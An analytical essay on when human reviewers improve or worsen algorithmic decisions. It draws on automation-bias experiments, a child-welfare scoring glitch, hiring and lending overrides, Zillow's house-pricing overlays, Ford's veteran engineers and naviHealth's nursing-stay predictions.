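Review raises accuracy only if d > f(1 − e)/e, where e is the model's error rate, d is the reviewers' detection rate and f is their false-alarm rate. If the model is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, reviewers must be more than 2.3 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one. The threshold rises to 9 times if the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and to 49 times if it is wrong in 2 per cent. Reviewers who raise accuracy with one model can therefore lower it when the firm buys a better one.

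### A glitch at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20 that a model calculated from welfare, criminal justice and health records. The software also flagged the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without an investigation.

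For a time, a fault made some database queries return zero, so the model missed parts of some families' histories and gave them the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The fault created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up on purpose, because it showed workers false scores in real abuse cases.

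Suppose a worker sees a score of 12 for two families. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should be 17, because the software missed an earlier investigation. Workers who simply followed the displayed score would investigate both kinds of family equally often.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

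This shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but they may not have realised that any score was wrong. A worker who listened to the call and read the family's records would investigate the second family more often even without noticing an error. Workers did not ignore the tool either. After they started using it, they investigated 77 per cent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65 per cent, and fewer of the others.

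Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) re-examined the glitch in a longer paper and found that it had not affected cases at random. Cases with scores that were too low tended to be riskier than even their corrected scores implied. Workers may have been responding to danger that neither the original nor the corrected score captured. Responding to such danger is useful, but it makes it hard to tell how many of the glitch's errors they caught. Most of the errors were also small.

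The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they recognised some of the false flags. But the later analysis contained only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar cases without a flag. Both findings can be true if false flags influenced workers, but less than genuine ones did. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed.

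Other studies have found similar asymmetries. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient towards violent offenders when the recommendation was too low. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, an error that gives a dangerous case a middling score may do little harm, but one that produces an extreme score could mislead people.

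Allegheny's workers had two advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The Allegheny results may not hold at a bank that gives its reviewers only the score.

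### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Laboratory experiments can measure detection more directly because the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

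The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) | Correct across all 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The very experienced radiologists did only slightly better, because they corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions but also rejected almost a fifth of the right ones. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that its most experienced radiologists added almost nothing.

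These figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, and people may behave differently when errors are rare. The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been harder to rate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

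The older study found that even very experienced radiologists were vulnerable to wrong suggestions. The newer one suggests they may resist false alarms completely, although it had only a few readers at each level of experience. Resisting a false alarm is also probably easier than finding an aneurysm the AI has missed, because the false alarm gives the reader a particular spot to check.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

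Reviewers might miss more errors if they believe the model is very accurate. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right decisions were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI and knew whether it was right about 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent or almost always.

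Recruiters working alone spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the AI that was 85 per cent accurate took about as long, while those with the AI that was 75 per cent accurate took about 10 seconds longer. The experiment's clearest result is that a visibly flawed AI made recruiters work harder, though people often cite it as proof that good AI makes workers lazy.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters working alone made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters using the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a second measure, which also gave credit for being confident when right, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

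Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead emphasises that the recruiters lowered the better AI's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, since it would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions differed only slightly. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and the other that it had performed "well".

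Even recruiters with the near-perfect AI were right only about 85 per cent of the time, because they kept overruling it. The more experienced recruiters did worse than the novices with this AI, but seemed to gain more from the least accurate one. Dell'Acqua reports overall accuracy, not the share of the AI's mistakes that each group caught, so the experiment cannot show whether recruiters spent the extra 10 seconds finding those mistakes.

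### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, to compare tasks with different scoring systems.

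| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for a firm deciding whether to keep reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and people with the AI reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, and people with the AI reached 90 per cent.

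Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, a firm's reviewers could move from the bird case towards the hotel case as they lose skill, even if the model doesn't change. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks that researchers choose may not resemble those in firms. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so it probably now outperforms the people it works with on more tasks. The −0.54 figure would then be relevant to more firms, although a company's scorecard may have improved much less than the leading AI systems.

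The Max Planck Society's more recent *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only one kind. People and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out when the researchers pooled the answers. This seems to contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, but in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may copy its mistakes, so fewer errors cancel out.

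### Overrides in real firms

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or so and had little to do with the participants' own jobs. Studies of overrides inside companies are more realistic, but managers choose which cases to override, so cause and effect are harder to establish.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had begun using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms' main problem was staff turnover, with half of new workers leaving within about 99 days, often after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 15 per cent, according to the NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

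The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. The managers weren't accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers either, because exceptions weren't linked to higher output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

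This result concerns managers' habits, so it does not mean that every exception was a mistake. The researchers also could not see job offers, so if a green applicant turned one down and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the data would wrongly record an exception. A manager with an unusually weak group of green applicants might have had good reason to hire a lower-rated one. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems, but only an experiment could remove them.

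Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants could override a data-driven decision tool (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*). They concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of letting managers override such tools. But Fogliato and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the effect of overrides can differ between groups of decisions. A company that banned all overrides because they lost money on average might therefore also prevent profitable ones.

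Human review had more favourable results in lending. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that supplies credit scores and gave half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust the machine's score. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders departed from the recommended credit limit, late payment fell more and sales orders were larger afterwards. The lenders chose when to use the slider, so the experiment tests the value of having the option and cannot show what would happen if every lender adjusted every score.

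In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, but only under some conditions. According to the researchers' slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI made them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought the officers back to make decisions with access to the AI's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

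### Good and bad overrides

These results seem to differ depending on what the reviewer knows and wants. At the Chinese lender, the officers' written comments recorded things the model was likely to miss. *AI-assisted Lending*, a set of slides about the research, lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or odd cash flows. An officer who learns that a lawsuit has been settled can add that fact, but one who feels that the model gives lawsuits too much weight is less likely to improve on it, because statistical methods usually combine evidence better than people do.

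Some overrides help because the model is optimised for too narrow a goal. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on store managers who changed automatic stock orders to account for the cost of handling products in the shop, which the system had left out. They also cite a study of prices for business customers in which human judgement was more useful for unusual or complex orders.

Extra information does not help if the reviewer misreads it or has a reason to misuse it. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers could meet applicants in person, yet the more often a manager overruled the hiring test, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, underwriters fell furthest behind the algorithm near approval thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if an underwriter earned a bonus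 for each loan.

How a firm presents the reviewer's job may also matter. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This is consistent with the hiring study, in which Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers rejected the advice, because Lu's officers were encouraged to evaluate the advice critically and could still accept it.

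### Rare, large failures

Average accuracy can mislead because it counts a slightly risky loan and a ruinous one as one error each. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person who made many ordinary prices slightly worse could still have been worth employing to stop the £0.01 fault. A simple automatic limit on prices would also have stopped it, so people are most useful for catching failures that nobody thought to write a rule for.

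In an invented example, a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 9,000 right. Reviewers correct 200 of its 1,000 mistakes but reverse 400 of its correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent. If each mistake costs $1,000, the overrides cost the lender a net $200,000 a year, on top of $300,000 in reviewers' wages.

Each year there is also a one-in-ten chance that a broken data feed makes the model approve hundreds of bad loans, at a cost of $10 million. No other check would catch it, but the reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of noticing in time to prevent the loss. Their expected value is therefore

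0.1 × 0.6 × $10,000,000 − $500,000 = $100,000 a year

If the reviewers had only a 20 per cent chance of noticing a model failure, they would cost the lender $300,000 a year more than they saved. They would break even at 50 per cent. Their accuracy on ordinary loans would be 88 per cent whatever that chance was, so the lender cannot use it to decide whether to keep them.

The lender's own experience might not help much either. There is a 35 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a broken feed, and during that time the reviewers would appear only to lose money. The lender could reduce the cost by letting reviewers raise an alarm but not reverse ordinary decisions. That would save up to $200,000 a year, provided the reviewers kept paying attention when they no longer decided anything.

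None of the studies above measured how often reviewers notice failures that are rare and large. Experimenters plant many errors so that they have enough to measure, and a reviewer who meets one error in five years may be far less alert. In Khoei's study, lenders with human underwriters fared better in the pandemic, but this does not show that anyone caught a model's mistakes.

Reviewers can miss a model failure even when it affects many cases, because whatever makes the first bad case look normal probably makes the others look normal too. If a reviewer had a 20 per cent chance of spotting each of 20 bad loans, and the chances were independent, the reviewer would spot at least one almost 99 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower.

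Someone must then connect the odd cases and suspect the model. Allegheny's workers made sound decisions in many cases with bad scores, but they do not seem to have traced those scores to a fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. The researchers also see a risk that workers would have trusted the displayed data and stopped looking at the original records, which had protected them from the glitch.

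## What happened at Zillow and Ford?

Neither Zillow nor Ford is a good example of a company trusting AI over its experts, though people often describe them that way. In November 2021 Zillow, a property website, expected to write off as much as $569 million after paying too much for thousands of houses. But it still employed people to price houses, and its managers allegedly offered more than either those people or the algorithm recommended. Ford has hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with costly faults in its cars. It admits that it paid too little attention to experienced engineers, but has not said that it replaced them with AI.

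### How Zillow priced a house

In April 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. Zillow planned to earn most of its money from fees, and aimed to keep its average return on each house within two percentage points of zero. Too low an offer would put off the seller, and Zillow would lose money at resale if it offered too much.

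Jeremy Jaeger, who bought Zillow shares in 2021, leads a lawsuit accusing the company of misleading investors. Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes how Zillow originally priced the homes it wanted to buy. The process usually started with the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's current value, which a human pricing expert then adjusted. Other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow used the result as its initial offer. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer.

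On 25 February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. By June, about 900,000 homes in 23 markets qualified for such an offer. Investors alleged that the change "eliminated the involvement of a pricing expert" and made Zillow more reliant on its algorithms, as the Western District of Washington summarised their claims in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case.

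This change is the part of the case that most resembles a firm reducing its expertise. But it affected only the initial offer, and Zillow still inspected each house before making a final offer. At least one acquisitions analyst was still pricing houses for Zillow throughout 2021.

Zillow's chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1 per cent. This was some evidence that its prices were good enough, but it left out the houses Zillow bought, which were more likely to be overpriced. Suppose Zillow offers $400,000 for each of two houses that look the same in its data, one worth $420,000 and the other $380,000. Its average error is zero, but the owner of the cheaper house is more likely to accept, so Zillow tends to buy the house it has overpriced. A pricing expert might catch this by finding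 out why the two houses differ in value.

### From offers that were too low to offers that were too high

In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had predicted, so the company's offers were too low. Its return before interest on the houses it sold in the first quarter was 5.49 per cent, well above its limit of 2 per cent. But it bought only 1,856 houses and was falling behind its main rival, Opendoor. A senior vice-president reportedly called the situation "code red".

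Drift caused Zillow's model to fail, and the company noticed within months. The unexpected profits and the reluctant sellers were both signs of the same error.

Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, which allegedly added automatic amounts, called overlays, to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had set. A former senior data scientist quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* believed that the first overlay, in late May or early June, raised offers by about 4% on average. By July the total was 7% to 8%. On a $400,000 house, the overlays would have added about $16,000 at first and $28,000 to $32,000 by July.

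The exact size of the additions is uncertain. Press reports describe one overlay that could add up to 7 per cent, while a former acquisitions analyst remembers the system adding $75,000 to a house priced at $800,000, or more than 9 per cent. The analyst first saw additions in March, on about a tenth of offers, and by September they applied to nine-tenths. The analyst could change other figures in the pricing spreadsheet but not the addition.

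Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. It told investors the growth reflected progress in strengthening its pricing models.

The company also tried to make its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs. A former renovation manager says average repair spending fell from $8,000–$10,000 a house to about $4,500. Zillow paid contractors less for the same work, and many began to refuse jobs. Unfinished houses piled up, each costing about $225 a day to hold. A 90-day delay would have cost about $20,000, as much as a 5 per cent overlay on a $400,000 house.

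Zillow stopped signing new contracts on 18 October 2021. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to write off another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. According to the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes.

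### Did the algorithm fail?

Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, blamed the closure on the company's inability to predict house prices accurately enough, and many people concluded that the algorithm had failed. But the investors' lawyers, Hagens Berman, argue in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that managers overrode the pricing model to buy more houses.

In a petition to the US Supreme Court, Zillow Group (2026) says that it adjusted prices to avoid offering too little while the market was rising, and that these adjustments overshot when price growth slowed in the summer of 2021. The two sides therefore agree on part of what happened.

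| Question | Investors' answer | Zillow's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did people adjust the algorithm's prices? | Yes, with overlays across the country | Yes, with manual adjustments |
| Why? | To meet targets for buying houses | To avoid offering too little in a rising market |
| Why did Zillow overpay? | The overlays pushed offers above what buyers would later pay | The adjustments overshot when price growth slowed |
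| Did Zillow mislead investors? | Yes, by crediting better models for the extra purchases | No |

A rough calculation suggests that the overlays were large enough to explain most of the loss. The $569 million loss works out at about $31,600 for each of the 18,000 homes. Zillow was reportedly planning to sell about 7,000 of its houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and an overlay of 7 or 8 per cent at that price would be $28,000 to $32,000. The match may be partly a coincidence, since not every house had an overlay of that size. The calculation also assumes that Zillow would have bought the same houses for less without the overlays, when it would have bought fewer.

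But Zillow was probably right to raise its offers somewhat. Its return of about 5.5 per cent in the first quarter was above the target range in its business plan. Paying 4 per cent more for houses would have cut the return to about 1.5 per cent, within that range, but paying 8 per cent more would have produced a loss of about 2.5 per cent, even if prices had kept rising as fast. On these figures, the first overlay looks like a reasonable correction to a model whose estimates were known to be too low, while the later ones left no margin for a slowdown in price growth. The comparison is approximate because Zillow had bought many of the houses it sold in the first quarter some months earlier.

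The same delay made the problem harder to see in the accounts. In September 2021 Zillow's chief operating officer told an investment conference that the second-quarter return had been 5.76 per cent. Zillow had probably bought most of the houses it sold that quarter before the overlays reached their full size. The houses it had overpaid for still needed repairs or buyers.

The overlays may not have been purely a human decision. The data scientist said that Zillow left its algorithms unchanged and added the overlays on top. But the acquisitions analyst believed that the overlays reflected the machine-learning team's view of what a house would be worth in 60 to 90 days, though the analyst could not give a specific basis for this. If the analyst was right, at least part of what the investors call an override was another forecast, and Zillow put a model's output, as well as managers' decisions,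 ahead of the analysts' judgement.

Separating the two would require a record of each step in pricing a house:

overpayment = (analyst's price − resale price) + overlay

Suppose the house that the analyst priced at $800,000 and Zillow priced at $875,000 later sold for $810,000. Zillow would have overpaid by $65,000, or 8 per cent of the resale price. Its pricing would look badly wrong, even though the analyst's price was only $10,000 too low. Barton said in November 2021 that Zillow's pricing errors had been as large as 7 per cent in some cases. Hagens Berman point out that 7 per cent is about the size of the overlays.

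### Staff complained, but the overlays stayed

Zillow's analysts voiced their doubts, unlike the account managers at the telecommunications company that Pachidi and colleagues studied. The acquisitions analyst told a manager that the additions were distorting prices, but the manager never followed up. Other analysts complained to the machine-learning team on Slack, the company's messaging app. The team was "completely adamant" that the system was working properly, according to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*.

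The analysts had a personal reason to complain, because Zillow judged them partly on the accuracy of their valuations and the additions made their results look worse. They also had evidence from houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days. The acquisitions analyst reviewed these houses and always concluded that they would have sold at the original price. But the analyst was assessing their own work and could not test what a buyer would have paid.

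Senior staff seem to have known that Zillow was paying more. When the data scientist asked whether the company was worried about overpaying, a supervisor replied that the company had a greater appetite for risk. A former renovation manager says local managers openly discussed paying too much on purpose, under instructions from Zillow's leadership.

If these accounts are accurate, Zillow had analysts who could spot the problem. In the Federal Reserve's terms, they had the competence for effective challenge but not the influence to change anything. Hiring more of them would have made little difference while the system added its overlay after the analysts had finished.

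The complaint, though, relies on five former employees whose accounts help the investors' case. It has no similar accounts from colleagues who thought the overlays were sensible, so it is not a fair sample of opinion inside Zillow. A manager in May 2021 also had some reason to distrust warnings about high offers, because Zillow had just spent months offering too little.

### What have the courts decided?

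No court has ruled on whether Zillow committed fraud. In December 2022 the district court allowed most of the case to proceed, dismissing only the claims about one exchange at an investment conference. In August 2024 it certified the case as a class action, which lets Jaeger sue on behalf of everyone who lost money on Zillow shares bought between 5 August and 2 November 2021.

Zillow appealed the class certification, and the case was stayed on 1 November 2024 (Hagens Berman, 2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the certification on 26 September 2025 (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2025). On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* docket, 2026). The trial is due to begin in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

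The timing of Zillow's disclosures may explain why so many people blamed the algorithm. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, at least a week after it announced the closure. The first reports of the closure therefore included Barton's explanation about unpredictable prices but no official account of the overlays. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the earlier announcements could still have corrected what Zillow had told investors, because they showed how badly its pricing was going.

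Even a verdict may not settle how far the algorithm was to blame. The jury will have to decide whether Zillow misled its investors, and a company can overpay for houses without breaking securities law if it is honest about what it is doing. Jaeger could also lose because the executives did not intend to deceive anyone, even if the overlays were a bad idea.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's mistakes took longer to discover, because a badly designed part can fail years after the company sells the car. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, puts the cost of Ford's recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, already more than any carmaker had issued in a full year. It expected to spend about $570 million on a problem affecting nearly 700,000 crossovers.

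In June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that AI was only as good as the information used to train it. He said that in earlier years Ford "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to its most knowledgeable engineers. The 350 veterans Ford has since hired include former employees and people from its suppliers. Bussewitz, reporting on companies that reversed AI-related cuts, writes that Ford promoted some of the veterans from within.

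The veterans train younger engineers and reprogram AI tools that have not worked well. They also run compulsory weekly design reviews, in which engineers look for ways a part could fail before the design reaches a factory. Ford calls the veterans "internal auditors".

Ford still uses automated inspection. It has more than 1,000 AI cameras in 33 plants, which together carry out millions of checks. The system uses ordinary smartphones to examine details such as hose and electrical connections. If it finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can fix the connection before the part moves down the line.

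The cameras and the design reviews catch different mistakes. A camera can detect whether a worker has attached a hose correctly. But a hose made of a material that will crack after two winters will still pass inspection if it is fitted correctly. An engineer who has seen that material fail before might reject it at the design stage, but could never check millions of connections by eye. Better cameras should therefore not make Ford's design reviewers less useful, though in Gan and Gan's model they might if both looked for the same errors.

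### Did Ford replace these engineers with AI?

Ford's executives have not said that the company dismissed engineers because it had AI, and Rogelberg does not report that it did. Bussewitz mentions Ford alongside Klarna, but Poon admitted only to neglecting experience. Rogelberg also does not say why the former employees among the 350 had left. Some may have retired or found better jobs. Those who came from suppliers may never have worked for Ford before.

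The veterans' current work does not suggest that AI directly replaced them either. A camera that checks hose connections could take over some of an assembly-line inspector's job, but not a design engineer's. Ford may have relied on other AI tools in design, and some of its tools were not good enough and had to be reprogrammed. That is evidence that the tools lacked expert knowledge, but tools can lack it whether or not a company has cut its experts.

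Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality survey in June 2026, up from tenth a year earlier. The survey covers problems owners report in the first 90 days, so it gives little information about parts that wear out early. Ford's rank also depends on how well its rivals did.

Ford's recall record is less encouraging so far. The company still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, and its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, could not say when the number of recalls would start to fall. Galhotra said these costs lag behind improvements in quality, which is plausible, since many of the cars now under recall left the factory before the veterans could have influenced them. A company that looks harder for faults may also find more of them at first. The record number of recalls in 2025, like the more encouraging survey result, is therefore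 weak evidence of whether the veterans have improved quality.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the veterans. Ford credits AI as well as experienced engineers, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, attributed the improvement most of all to "old-fashioned hard work". He also said that falling warranty and recall costs were saving the company hundreds of millions of dollars, but did not say how much of this came from the design reviews.

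The veterans would need to prevent only a few faults to be worth their pay. Assuming each costs Ford $200,000 a year, all 350 would cost $70 million, about 1.5 per cent of the $4.8 billion that recalls were costing in 2024. Avoiding one recall on the scale of the 2025 crossover problem would pay for them for eight years.

### Lost expertise or lost influence?

The main difference between Zillow's analysts and Ford's veterans is what they can do about a mistake. The analysts could object, but Zillow still added the overlay to the offer. Ford's veterans run a compulsory review while changing a design is still relatively cheap. A company that hires experts without giving them a similar role could end up in the same position as Zillow in the summer of 2021.

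Zillow's managers wanted more houses quickly, and carmakers face similar pressure from launch dates and sales targets. But Ford has not publicly described a case in which its veterans delayed a profitable new model, so it is hard to know whether they would keep their authority if they seriously conflicted with the sales plan.

Both companies also changed several things at once, so the effect of the experts' role is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes. Zillow raised its offers and cut its repair budgets shortly before the housing market cooled. Ford hired engineers while it was expanding its use of AI and trying to change its culture.

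Opendoor is a partial comparison for Zillow. It also bought houses with the help of algorithms in the same market, and it carried on after Zillow stopped, which suggests that the market alone did not make Zillow's exit inevitable. But Opendoor had been in the business longer, and its pricing was disputed. It agreed to pay $39 million to settle claims that it had misled investors about its algorithm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

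The two cases are also famous because of how they turned out. If another company had stopped having pricing experts help set its initial offers and made money, its investors would have had no reason to sue, and its former analysts would probably never have described the change to a lawyer. Cases like these can therefore show how a company ignores or restores expert judgement, but not how often ignoring it leads to large losses.

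Better evidence may already exist in the companies' records. For each house, Zillow could compare the algorithm's price, the analyst's price and the overlay with what a buyer eventually paid. That would show whether the analysts had improved on the algorithm, at least for houses whose owners accepted an offer. Ford could count the design faults that its veterans find and its AI tools miss, and check how many would have led to a recall.

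## What happens when staff remain but are pressed to follow the model?

A firm can keep all its reviewers and still lose the benefit of their judgement if it penalises them for disagreeing with the model. Journalists reported that staff at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for private health insurers, had to keep patients' stays close to a computer's prediction or risk dismissal. UnitedHealth Group, which has owned naviHealth since 2020, denies that the prediction decides anyone's coverage, and no court has ruled on the question. Michigan's state unemployment agency instead removed human review and let a computer system accuse people of fraud. The state later found that 93 per cent of the accusations nobody had reviewed were wrong.

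### Predicting a nursing-home stay

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays for time in a skilled nursing facility if a patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. More than half of people eligible for Medicare now use a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so the insurer saves money when a stay is shorter.

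naviHealth's model, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), it uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then predicts the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

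UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes who uses these predictions. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a patient still qualifies, the decision goes to one of about 122 doctors called medical directors. Coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home, and to help choose the date of the patient's next review, although they can pick a different date.

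That date can affect the outcome even if the doctor never sees the prediction. Suppose two patients recover equally slowly and would be borderline cases at any review. The model predicts 16 days for one and 24 for the other, and coordinators review each patient around the predicted day. The first patient risks losing cover about eight days sooner.

### The 1 per cent target

A 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT found that naviHealth had told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the model projected, and had later tightened this to 1 per cent. The Online News Association's *Denied by AI* says employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or "face termination". STAT (2023) also obtained internal messages from employees who had tried to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. They complained in 2021 that more senior people were overruling them,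 including when patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

How much pressure such a target creates depends on whether it applies to the whole company or to each employee. Suppose the model is exactly right on average and predicts a mean stay of 17 days, but individual stays differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 8 days. For a group of n patients, the typical gap between the average stay and the average prediction is

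8 / √n days

For a coordinator with 50 patients, the typical gap is 1.13 days, while a 1 per cent target allows only 0.17. The coordinator would meet that target by chance about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a 3 per cent target. To meet the 1 per cent target reliably, the coordinator would have to end some stays to match the prediction. But across 100,000 patients the typical gap shrinks to 0.025 days, so the company as a whole could meet the same target without pressing anyone. The reporters call it an "overall target" but also describe pressure on individual employees.

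A target like this can also hide the model's mistakes. If a patient needs 25 days but leaves on day 17 because the model predicted 17, the records will show an accurate prediction. If the company then adds that stay to its database, the model will predict shorter stays for similar patients. It is not known whether naviHealth did this.

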